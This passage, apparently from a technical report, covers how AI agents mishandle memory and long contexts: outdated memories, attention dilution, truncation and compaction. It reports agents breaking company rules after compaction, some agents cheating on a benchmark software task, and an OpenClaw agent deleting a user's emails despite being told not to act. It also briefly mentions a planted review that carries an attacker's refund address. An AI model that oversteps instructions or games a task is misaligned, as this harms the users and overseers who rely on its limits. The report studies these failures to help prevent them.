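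Records from LightMem, an existing memory system, show that the failure began when it stored the new remark. The three closest existing memories included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated memories for revision, leaving the rest in the store with the same standing as the new information. For the first two kinds of question, its search later returned the newer information 77.5% of the time. Even then, 99.0% of its answers to the false-premise questions were wrong.

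### Revising memories at write time

CUPMEM, a prototype by the same team, makes that decision when new information arrives. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts any change in the user's circumstances from the new conversation and files it under a category such as health, location or transport.
2. It searches for older memories that the change might affect, including those in other categories. An injury filed under health leads it to check the commute.
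3. A model decides whether each old memory remains valid, has expired or has a replacement. If the old memory is unsafe to use but the new situation is unclear, CUPMEM marks it as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, CUPMEM answers from the memories that are still active and rejects assumptions based on expired ones.

The "unknown" label suits the cyclist, who has said nothing about how to get to work with a broken leg.

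With the same underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from questions that referred to the old memory, either directly or as a premise. CUPMEM was still weak at acting on a change without being prompted, scoring 32% on changes to the same subject and 43% on inferred consequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% with no memory software. An assistant might therefore correctly tell the user that the cycling has stopped and still produce a poor plan for the week.

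Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, track how memories depend on one another. Suppose the refund agent has stored that a customer lives in Leeds, concluded that the Leeds shop is the nearest place to return a parcel, and used that conclusion to plan a drop-off. If the customer moves to Bristol, all three records need attention, although the customer has contradicted only the first. PACMI follows the links between them and gives each record one of four states:

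- Active: the record still applies.
- Needs verification: something it relied on has changed, as with the nearest shop.
- Historical only: it is useful mainly for questions about the past, as with the planned drop-off.
- Superseded: newer information has replaced it, as with the Leeds address.

The links matter because similarity does not reliably show which notes a change affects. A note that the customer's sister lives in Leeds closely resembles the customer's old address, but the customer's move does not affect it.

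PACMI's developers tested it on 100 cases they had written. Each case had one question about the present, one about the past and one with an outdated premise. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the best alternative made 29.

| Method | Present | Outdated premise | Past | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Search by similarity and recency | 100% | 39% | 95% | 78% |
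| Rewriting old memories in place | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| A version of CUPMEM | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| Linked notes (a version of A-MEM) | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

These results do not show that tracking dependencies improves answers. The researchers supplied the links by hand, and finding them in ordinary notes is an unsolved problem. When they switched off the step that follows the links, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated premises raised errors on those questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. Each case also had only six old memories, so the model could usually see the new information regardless of the labels. Following the links may matter more in a larger store, which this experiment did not test.

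The premise check adds a model call to each question. Over the whole test, PACMI made 400 extra calls, compared with 100 for the other methods that update their memories. Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator could run the check only when the search returns a record that is no longer active. The version of CUPMEM in the table is their own adaptation and doesn't follow changes into other categories, so its 80% is weak evidence of how well the original would do.

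### Where "newest wins" fails

A rule that the newest record always wins would handle the retailer's two policy pages correctly. It goes wrong in at least three situations.

The newest record may be false. The planted review with the attacker's refund address is probably more recent than the retailer's own page, so a ranking that rewards recency would place it higher. A page with next month's refund terms is also newer than the page in force. The harness has to check who wrote each record and when it takes effect before comparing their ages.

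The newest record may also be temporary. The cyclist with the broken leg may be riding again by spring, and an assistant that had deleted the cycling memory could not restore it. *STALE* allows for temporary changes by estimating the last date on which each new circumstance would still matter and setting its questions before that date. A retailer's longer return period for Christmas purchases creates the same problem, because the ordinary period applies again afterward. The Christmas page needs an end date, and the ordinary page has to stay in the collection.

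An old record can be the right answer to a question about the past. In the PACMI test, the method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of such questions correctly because it had destroyed the earlier values, while plain similarity search answered all of them correctly. The expired page still applies to the customer who bought a kettle in August, but the agent can honour the 60 days only if the retailer has kept that page and recorded which purchases it covers.

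## Long contexts that fit the window but are used badly

In the buried-policy example, the agent applies a neighbouring record even though the kettle policy is in its context. The right remedy depends on whether the cause is the neighbouring records, the length of the text or the number of steps the agent has to take. Researchers disagree about which matters most.

### How attention divides

Most current language models use an operation called attention to decide which parts of the context affect the next token. Each attention head (one of many small units that work in parallel) gives every item in the context a score s, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into weights:

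αᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. The weights always sum to one, so increasing one item's weight reduces the total weight left for the others.

Suppose τ = 1, the right policy scores 5 and every other record scores 0. With 100 other records, the right policy gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 100), or about 60% of the attention. With 1,000, its share falls to 13% even though the other records still score 0, an effect called attention dilution.

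A second problem is that real scores vary, so the more records there are, the more likely it is that at least one scores very high by chance. Ghaffari and colleagues derive a limit on accuracy from this effect.

### The distractor bound

Their simplified model has one decisive item and N distractors, and uses these symbols:

- γ is the highest score the decisive item can get.
- σ is the standard deviation of the distractors' scores, which follow a normal distribution with mean zero.
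- ρ is the share of attention the decisive item needs if the model is to use it reliably.
- a₀ is the highest accuracy the model can reach without that share, for example by guessing.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.
- b is the score at which a single distractor can push the decisive item down to the share ρ:

b = γ + τ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

If ρ is one half, b equals γ, because two items with equal scores split the attention evenly. The bound follows in four steps:

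1. If any distractor scores b or more, the decisive item gets at most the share ρ, even if the other distractors get nothing.
2. The decisive item can therefore get more than ρ only if all N distractors score below b.
3. Each distractor does so with probability Φ(b/σ). If the scores are independent, all N do so with probability Φ(b/σ)ᴺ.
4. Accuracy is at most 1 in those cases and at most a₀ in the rest.

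The expected accuracy A with N distractors therefore satisfies

A ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) Φ(b/σ)ᴺ

For example, if b = 3σ and a₀ = 0.2, each distractor has about a 1 in 740 chance of reaching b. With 100 distractors, Φ(3)¹⁰⁰ is 0.874, so accuracy is at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.874, or about 0.90. With 1,000 distractors, the limit is 0.41.

A better model could offset the effect of more distractors by separating the decisive item more clearly from the rest. Holding the limit at 0.90 requires a margin b of about 3.65σ with 1,000 distractors and about 5.15σ with a million. The required margin grows slowly, roughly as σ√(2 ln N), but if the margin stays fixed as N grows, the limit eventually falls to a₀.

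N is the number of items that compete with the evidence, and it can be far smaller than the number of tokens. Adding fifty policies for other kettles to the refund agent's context might raise N by fifty, while pasting in a novel might barely change it.

### How far the bound describes real models

The derivation assumes independent, normally distributed scores, a single decisive item and a sharp threshold for using it. Real models have many heads and layers, and an answer may depend on several items. When Ghaffari and colleagues measured attention in two small open models, the scores were not normally distributed and, with 100 distractors, were not independent. The highest scores in Llama-3-8B were still within 7% of the predicted √(2 ln N), but one of the three measurements on Gemma-3-4B was far off.

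The accuracy tests are small. GPT-4o had to find one fact in a passage that also contained several decoys, with 10 trials at each length. It was right 10 out of 10 times with 100 surrounding sentences, and 8 out of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. A difference of two answers could be chance. The N in this test also counted all the surrounding sentences, most of them ordinary prose from a novel, so it isn't the same quantity as the N in the formula.

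In another test, Gemma-3-4B had to report a secret code from a context with 50 distractors. Accuracy fell from 100% with no close decoys to 67% with one and 33% with two. But the decoys used the same wording as the evidence and differed only in the number, so the model had no evident way to tell which code was correct. A model choosing at random would score 50% with one decoy and 33% with two. With only 15 trials per condition, the results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

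The most useful test kept the context at 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and changed only the records around the one with the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when those other records were about unrelated objects. When all the records followed the same template and differed only in the person described, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, but about a third of its calls had failed for technical reasons, which may have skewed the sample. GPT-4.1 always cited the right record, even when its answer was wrong, so a correct citation doesn't guarantee that the model used the record correctly.

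The retailer's policies also consist of hundreds of records that share one template. Surprisingly, records about people with the same surname as the target did less harm than records about people with quite different names. An operator who removes only the records with similar names may therefore leave most of the competing records in place.

### Position in the context

Early research on long contexts focused on where the evidence appeared in the context. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which answered the question, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages.

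The curve has not held up as a general rule. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long-context models, extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. In July 2025, Chroma tried 11 positions in a simple search task and found no notable difference between them. Moving the key policy to the end of the context is easy to try, but an operator should test whether it helps on the model in use.

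### Chroma's study of 18 models

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The company sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in the result. In its basic test, Chroma hid one sentence (the "needle") in a long text (the "haystack") and asked the model about that sentence. The needle and question stayed the same as the haystack grew, so the question got no harder.

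Performance fell with length in every experiment, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the needle, the passage that answered it. Adding one distractor, a passage related to the needle that didn't answer the question, lowered performance, and adding four lowered it further. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, the distractors gave advice from a professor or advice the writer no longer believed. Some distractors lowered performance more than others, and these differences were larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

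All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order. The subject matter was unchanged, so the result is hard to explain by topic alone, and the team offers no mechanism for it.

The test closest to a customer service application used 306 questions about past conversations. Models received either the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason first helped with both versions, but they still did better with the short one. This comparison shows the most that selection could achieve, because the short versions relied on labels that identified the relevant parts, which a real harness would have to find itself.

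### Length without competition

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distractors alone explain why models use long contexts badly. It split short problems into evidence and a question, then put filler between them that didn't compete with the evidence.

Researchers tested whether models could still find the evidence in a long input by asking them to copy it exactly. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as in the short version, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. The copying and answering were separate runs, so a model might copy evidence correctly on request and still overlook it while solving the problem.

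The team then replaced the filler with blank space, and finally masked it so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows accuracy without filler and the percentage-point change with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Change | Mistral-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
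| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Masked tokens have zero weight, so neither dilution nor distractors can explain these losses. The only remaining difference from the short version is the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues connect the loss to training, in which some positions are much more common than others. Distance can't be the whole cause, though, because performance still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the blank space came first and the evidence came right before the question.

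Both of these models are small, and larger models of the time held up much better with blank filler. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly after 30,000 blank tokens. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained about 6. The distractor bound describes one cause of context rot, and this experiment shows another that may matter less in stronger models.

### From 8,000 to a million tokens

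Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The benchmark has 6,438 items covering retrieval, aggregation, reasoning, question answering, learning from examples, code and memory, plus a group of realistic tasks tested only at their original lengths. For each ability, the team averages the score s over the tested lengths ℓ₀ to ℓₙ:

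AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × [s(ℓᵢ) + s(ℓᵢ₊₁)]/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Longer intervals count for more, so the interval from 512,000 to a million tokens makes up about half of the full score. The overall score combines three groups of abilities and penalises weakness in any one of them.

| Model | Average up to 128,000 tokens | Average up to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77 | 71 |
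| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 52 |

These averages include the easier short lengths. Between 128,000 and a million tokens, a group of models that includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5 to 15 points. Others fell more sharply. GLM-4.7 dropped from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, but its window holds only about 200,000 and the test software cut the middle out of inputs that were too long, so that drop is at least partly due to overflow.

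An overall score can hide much larger losses on some types of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average for retrieval fell from 85 to 50 when longer inputs were included, while it still scored 98 on learning from examples. The realistic tasks have the same score in both columns, which also makes the overall decline look smaller. For a retailer that needs to find one record among thousands, the retrieval score is more relevant.

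*ATLAS* shows what a user can expect at each length, but it does not isolate the effect of length. For example, its longer reasoning problems are also harder because they contain larger graphs to search. The newest models it tests already have successors, which may lose less performance as length increases.

### Length or number of steps

In September 2026, Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argued that long agent runs fail because of the number of dependent steps and not the length of the context. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine models. In three of its four kinds of task, the model receives a series of operations, such as deposits to several accounts, and must report the result. Mittal gave models the same operations in three conditions:

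- Natural: one operation arrives per turn, and the model sees the whole history.
- Compressed: the operations arrive over the same number of turns, but the model sees only a recent part of the history and a record of the current state.
- Padded: all the operations arrive in a single message. Despite the name, this condition adds no filler.

Mittal measured how the odds of success, P/(1 − P), changed each time the number of operations doubled. Each doubling multiplied the odds by about 0.64 in the natural condition, 0.50 in the compressed condition and 0.67 in the padded condition (log-odds slopes of −0.44, −0.69 and −0.40). Shortening the history made the decline significantly steeper. Putting everything in one message lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same.

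In the fourth task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with four links, 20% of the time with eight and 7% with sixteen. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 100% with four links to 27% with sixteen.

These results are good evidence that dependent steps cause failures by themselves, and that cutting an agent's history can do harm. They don't show that length is harmless, because no condition added irrelevant text. Mittal reports no token counts, but 32 short operations would be far shorter than the inputs on which other studies found losses. The compressed condition shortened the context but also removed earlier working that the model may have needed. Most of the models were several generations old.

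Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, made the opposite comparison, keeping an agent's tasks the same and adding only padding. On harmless tasks with step-by-step instructions, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% when 200,000 random tokens followed the task description. Grok 4 Fast's score fell to zero, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell by about 10 points. This shows that length can hurt agents too, but few real histories consist of random tokens, and the two models that lost the most were small or built for speed.

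*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a realistic task, in which agents answer hard questions by searching through many pages. The agents often gave up, or offered an answer they had said they couldn't confirm, long before the window was full. This happened in 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs on one benchmark, and telling the agent to keep searching reduced the rate only to 57.8%.

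Xia and colleagues then tried seven ways of shortening the history, including compaction, deleting old search results and giving parts of the task to subagents. All seven raised average accuracy for both models. Qwen3.5-397B rose from 54.4% to between 59.3% and 64.9%, and GLM-4.7 rose from 51.8% to between 57.5% and 60.4%. The agents also searched much more. On the hardest benchmark, Qwen's average number of tool calls rose from 22 to between 41 and 58, so some of the gain may come from the extra searching that a shorter history allowed.

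| Study | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Filler added to the same problem | Small models did much worse, larger ones slightly |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Random text added to the same agent task | Two of three models did much worse |
| Mittal | History removed from a chain of operations | Success fell faster as steps increased |
| Xia and colleagues | Old search results removed or summarised | Accuracy rose, with more steps |

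The two accounts are compatible if the effect of shortening the context depends on what is removed. Every past deposit affects a bank balance, whereas most of the pages a search agent opens don't help it find the answer. One wrong deposit also makes the final balance wrong, but the agent can try another search after one fails.

Context length and the number of steps can also compound each other's effect on failure rates. If a growing context lowers an agent's per-step reliability from 99% to 98% for the last 50 of 100 steps, its chance of completing all 100 drops from 37% to 22%. To separate the two causes, an operator would have to repeat the same steps with different amounts of irrelevant text in the context.

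### Selecting evidence before answering

The distractor bound suggests choosing K items from the context and answering from those alone. The exponent in the bound falls from N to K if the selection always keeps the decisive item, but if it discards that item, the model can at best guess. Ghaffari and colleagues call the probability of discarding needed evidence the recall penalty, η.

Their formula simply adds η to the upper bound. This is mathematically valid, but it raises the limit on accuracy, so it cannot show what a miss costs. If accuracy is at most a₀ whenever the evidence is missing, a tighter version is

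A ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀)(1 − η) Φ(b/σ)ᴷ

In the earlier example, with b = 3σ and a₀ = 0.2, 1,000 distractors limited accuracy to 0.41. Keeping only 16 of them raises the limit to 0.94 if the selection loses the evidence 6% of the time (η = 6%), and to 0.82 if η is 21%. With 100 distractors, the limit was already 0.90, so selection with an η of 21% lowers it. Selection breaks even in that case when η is about 11%. This estimate is optimistic, because a search keeps the distractors that most resemble the question, which are the strongest competitors.

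The team tested the trade-off on GPT-4.1 with 100 questions that each required two passages. One condition supplied all the passages, and the other supplied the 16 that ranked highest on BM25, a standard score based on shared words.

| Context length | Both needed passages kept | Correct with everything | Correct with the top 16 | Correct with everything, where both were kept | Correct with the top 16, where both were kept |
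|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94% | 66% | 64% | 66% | 68% |
| 32,000 | 92% | 65% | 65% | 67% | 70% |
| 128,000 | 86% | 59% | 64% | 64% | 71% |
| 256,000 | 82% | 59% | 58% | 62% | 68% |
| 512,000 | 79% | 57% | 59% | 59% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 had no measurable trouble with the full context up to 32,000 tokens, and selection did not help. At 512,000 tokens, selection added 11 points on the questions where it kept both passages, but it dropped at least one of them in 21% of cases, which cancelled most of the gain.

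Keeping more passages recovered some of the loss. With 192 passages at the longest length, the search kept both needed passages 93% of the time, and accuracy was 64%, against 57% for the full context. With only 100 questions, that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The selected context was about 25,000 tokens instead of 504,000, so the lower cost would justify selection even if accuracy were equal.

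A model can also select the relevant evidence itself. Du and colleagues had models recite the evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh call containing only the recitation. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a harder test that required finding the right documents, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points. The team did not report that test for the smaller open models, because those models recited the wrong evidence and scored below the baseline. Recitation also saves less than a search does, because the model must first read the whole context.

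The refund agent can do better than either method because the order record already gives the product and the country. The harness can use these to select the matching policy with ordinary code before the model sees any policies. This fails if a policy record has the wrong country, or if a rule applies to every product. For example, the rule that a manager must approve refunds above $500 probably has no product field, so a filter on kettles would discard it. The harness has to add such general rules separately.

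## Contexts that exceed the window: rejection, truncation and compaction

Selecting evidence keeps a context short, but a long conversation can still outgrow the window. In the refund agent's longest chat, the $500 approval rule disappeared when the harness compacted the history. A service can also respond to an oversized context by rejecting the request, cutting old material or stopping the answer partway. Engineers can see the error from a rejection, but a silent cut may show up only as a worse answer.

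### What happens at the limit

What happens when a context exceeds the window depends on the provider and the settings. The table covers Claude, OpenAI's models, Cohere (which supplies models to businesses) and Ollama (a program that runs open models on the user's own hardware). The truncation settings come from OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for developers, and from Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* The account of Ollama comes from FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of an online course.

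| Service and setting | At the limit | What the harness receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 and later | The model stops partway through its answer | A partial answer and a code giving the reason |
| Earlier Claude models | The request fails | An error |
| OpenAI, default | The request fails | An error |
| OpenAI, "auto" truncation | The service drops items from the start of the conversation | An answer |
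| Cohere, automatic truncation | The service drops the least relevant retrieved documents | An answer, or an error if the rest still doesn't fit |
| Ollama | The program drops the oldest messages but keeps system messages where it can | An answer, with the cut recorded only in a debug log |

OpenAI's "auto" setting, Cohere's truncation and Ollama can all drop text without an error, but not the same text. Dropping the oldest messages removes the start of the chat, where the refund customer gave the order number. Dropping the documents ranked least relevant keeps the order number but may remove the approval rule, because a page about refunds above $500 might not closely resemble a question about a kettle.

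An operator can also miss a truncated reply. On newer Claude models, Anthropic accepts a request even if the input plus the maximum answer length exceeds the window. If the reply is cut off and the harness ignores the stop code, the customer sees a partial reply presented as complete. OpenAI likewise warns that it may cut off output that exceeds the window.

Some harnesses recover from a rejection automatically. According to Anthropic, when a request is too long, Claude Code retries with a smaller allowance for the answer, or compacts the conversation if that can't work. Ollama shifts the history by default, but developers can make it return an error instead by changing a setting listed in its code reference on pkg.go.dev.

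Actual limits may differ from documented ones. A developer reported in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the "auto" setting cut any input above about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, although the models could hold far more. This is a single report. Operators can check for the same problem by comparing the number of tokens sent with the number billed.

### A token budget for the refund agent

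The harness can avoid most of these outcomes by working out in advance how much room the history has. If W is the context window, F the fixed material sent with every call, A the space reserved for the answer and M a safety margin, the room for history is

H = W − F − A − M

The figures below are illustrative, for a model with a window of 200,000 tokens.

| Item | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Context window (W) | 200,000 |
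| System instructions, tool definitions and stored notes (F) | 3,000 + 2,000 + 1,000 |
| Answer, including any written reasoning (A) | 16,000 |
| Margin for counting errors (M) | 10,000 |
| Room for history (H) | 168,000 |

Suppose each round of the chat adds 6,000 tokens for the customer's message, an order record, five policy passages and the reply. The history then has room for 28 rounds. Most of that space goes to order records and policy passages that the customer never sees.

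The same agent would fail immediately on a small local machine. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default window is about 4,000 tokens on a computer with less than 24 GiB of video memory, and the agent's fixed material alone takes 6,000. With 24 to 48 GiB, the default is about 32,000 tokens, which leaves room for one round after subtracting the same answer reserve and a 5% margin. Ollama advises setting at least 64,000 tokens for agents.

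Some of an advertised window may not be available for input. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini consistently rejected inputs of about 300,000 tokens, although its documented window is 400,000. In Fetch Rewards' *Experiment Report*, a shopping assistant built on GPT-5-mini, which has the same nominal window, failed at about 272,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues suspect that a hidden system prompt caused the rejections they saw. Reserving 128,000 tokens for output would also explain the failures, since that would leave 272,000 for input.

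Material that the provider adds can also fill the context window. In *Responses API*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a developer kept getting an error that the input was too long, even though users typed only short messages. The developer suspected that the extra input came from OpenAI's file search or from the earlier conversation, which the application had OpenAI reload.

Compaction has to start before the window is full, because the model needs room to read the history it is summarising. Anthropic's default trigger is 150,000 input tokens. The refund agent's budget allows 174,000 input tokens, so if the agent is just under the trigger, a tool result of more than 24,000 tokens takes it over budget in one step. The harness should limit the size of tool results as well as watch the total.

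### How compaction works

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on the company's servers:

1. The service compares the input with the trigger.
2. If the input is larger, the model writes a summary of the conversation.
3. The service stores the summary in a marked block and continues the response from there.
4. The harness adds the response to its history. On later requests, the service drops everything before the block.

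The default prompt calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules. A developer's own prompt replaces the default instead of adding to it. An optional pause after the summary lets the harness put back recent messages or instructions.

OpenAI's version is harder to inspect because, according to OpenAI, compaction produces an encrypted item that people can't read. An operator therefore can't check whether the approval rule is in it. OpenAI says one form of the service returns all the user's messages followed by a single compaction item, so a rule that the customer typed would survive word for word. The refund agent's approval rule came from a search result, so it would survive only if the encrypted item included it.

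In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) added five compaction methods to OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. They left a sixth method, which uses separate contexts for subtasks, for future work.

| Method | How it shortens the context | What happens to an approval rule found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | The working model summarises the whole history | It survives if the summary includes it |
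| Summary by a smaller model | A cheaper model writes the summary | It survives if the summary includes it |
| Summary without old reasoning | The harness deletes older written reasoning, then asks for a summary | It survives if the summary includes it |
| Clearing old tool results | Code replaces older results with a placeholder | It disappears with the search result |
| Saving history to a file | The harness saves a full copy and the summary gives its location | The agent can recover it by opening the file |
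| Separate contexts for subtasks | Subagents do parts of the work and return their results | A subagent sees it only if someone passes it on |

Clearing tool results needs no model call and, unlike summarizing, can't introduce a false statement. In the tested version, the harness kept the latest exchange, about 40,000 tokens of recent results, and the name and arguments of each older call. The refund agent's context would therefore still show that it had searched for a refund policy, but not what the policy said.

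### Rules that disappear from the summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, June 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each scenario began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. Software checked the resulting tool call, for instance by reading the recipient's address, so the main result didn't depend on a model's judgment.

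None of the seven models broke the rule when it was in the full context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, with 27 runs per model.

For five of the models, a separate model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% in the 90 runs where the summary kept the rule and 38% in the 315 where it didn't. Some of these runs included deliberate interference, which can make a summary more likely to omit a rule, so the 38% doesn't reflect ordinary compaction alone.

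A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the omission causes the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when the same summary included the rule. It also never broke the rule in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length was not the cause.

The choice of summariser affected rule-breaking more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM's. An operator who tests only the agent's model could therefore miss rule-breaking caused by the summariser.

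The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. Compaction added no violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool result.

Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Models often refuse requests that violate such norms even without a rule in the context. A safety test that covers only those requests would miss violations of the retailer's approval rule.

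These rates come from a demanding test, in which Chen used very short summaries and the request to break the rule always came afterwards. The violation rate fell from 28% with a 15-word limit on the summary to 7% with a 300-word limit. But violations also occurred with an existing summariser from LangMem, a library for agent memory, reaching 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM-5.1 in 20 runs each.

In a study that first appeared in August 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how many "side constraints" survive compaction. These are instructions about how to do a task that continue to apply, such as showing a draft before sending any email. The researchers placed 15 of them in conversations of about 100,000 tokens, drawn from chats, tool use and research tasks, and then compacted the conversations. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived.

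That average covers very different methods. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the rules, because the rules were usually at the start. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer contexts, kept between 6.7% and 98% of them, depending on the type of conversation. The lowest rates came from chats the team assembled from many shorter conversations on similar topics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the greater number of turns, or the looser connection between the parts, may explain this. But even in 126 coding tasks where the rules came from the original request, no method kept more than 28.6%.

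Users could only modestly improve a rule's chances of surviving compaction. In the tool-use conversations, calling a rule important raised retention from 24% to 38% for the open model gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's summary prompt. Repeating a rule also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. Conversation length had a larger effect, with retention of about 90% in some conversations of 10,000 tokens. Compacting earlier might therefore save more rules each time, but it would also mean more compactions, each of which could lose some.

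### Why benchmark scores barely change

In October 2026, Salle and colleagues found that two leading models did not do worse when they compacted more often, even though compaction can lose a lot of information. They tested agents on three long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding software and training small language models. They varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest.

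Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have windows of about a million tokens, barely changed on the research and software tasks. Results on the training task varied too much to support a conclusion. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest trigger and about 0.60 with triggers of 260,000 tokens or more.

None of the other compaction methods clearly beat a plain self-summary, and some did worse with particular models. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed within the margin of error. Saving the full history to a file, which in principle loses nothing, brought no improvement either.

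The same summaries omitted rules. In the software task, the instructions prohibited copying the original program and using the internet, and required the submission to be an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, although the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. By the tenth summary, the average was 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

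Each summary replaces the one before it, so a lost rule comes back only if something restates it. The first summaries kept about 69% of the rules, and 36% were left after ten summaries. If every later summary had independently lost rules at the same rate as the first, under 3% would have been left. Losses are therefore not independent, partly because some models keep rules much more reliably than others.

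Scores can stay high after a compaction because the agent's work is on disk. A coding agent can open its files, see what it has written and run the tests again. The files show what the program does so far, but not that the agent must stay off the internet. The benchmark score mostly measures whether the program works, so it can stay the same even if the agent loses all three rules.

Conversations with real users support this explanation. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user instructions from 44 coding sessions and checked whether each one survived the next summary. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, 81% of the instructions survived. This isn't comparable to the 17% in the side-constraint study, because it includes requirements for the product itself and comes from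 different models and software.

Salle and colleagues did not show that the missing rules caused misconduct. Some agents cheated on the software task, but they started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. An agent that is already cheating may also be less likely to include the rules in its summary. The main comparison covered only two software projects and three research papers, so modest effects on scores could have gone unnoticed.

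Like the coding agent, the refund agent can retrieve information again after a compaction. It can look up the order, and the approval rule is still in the retailer's document collection. But the agent has no reason to search for a rule that its summary doesn't mention. It can complete the refund without checking the rule, and a measure of resolved complaints would count the $800 payment as a success.

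### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails in the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction in the process.

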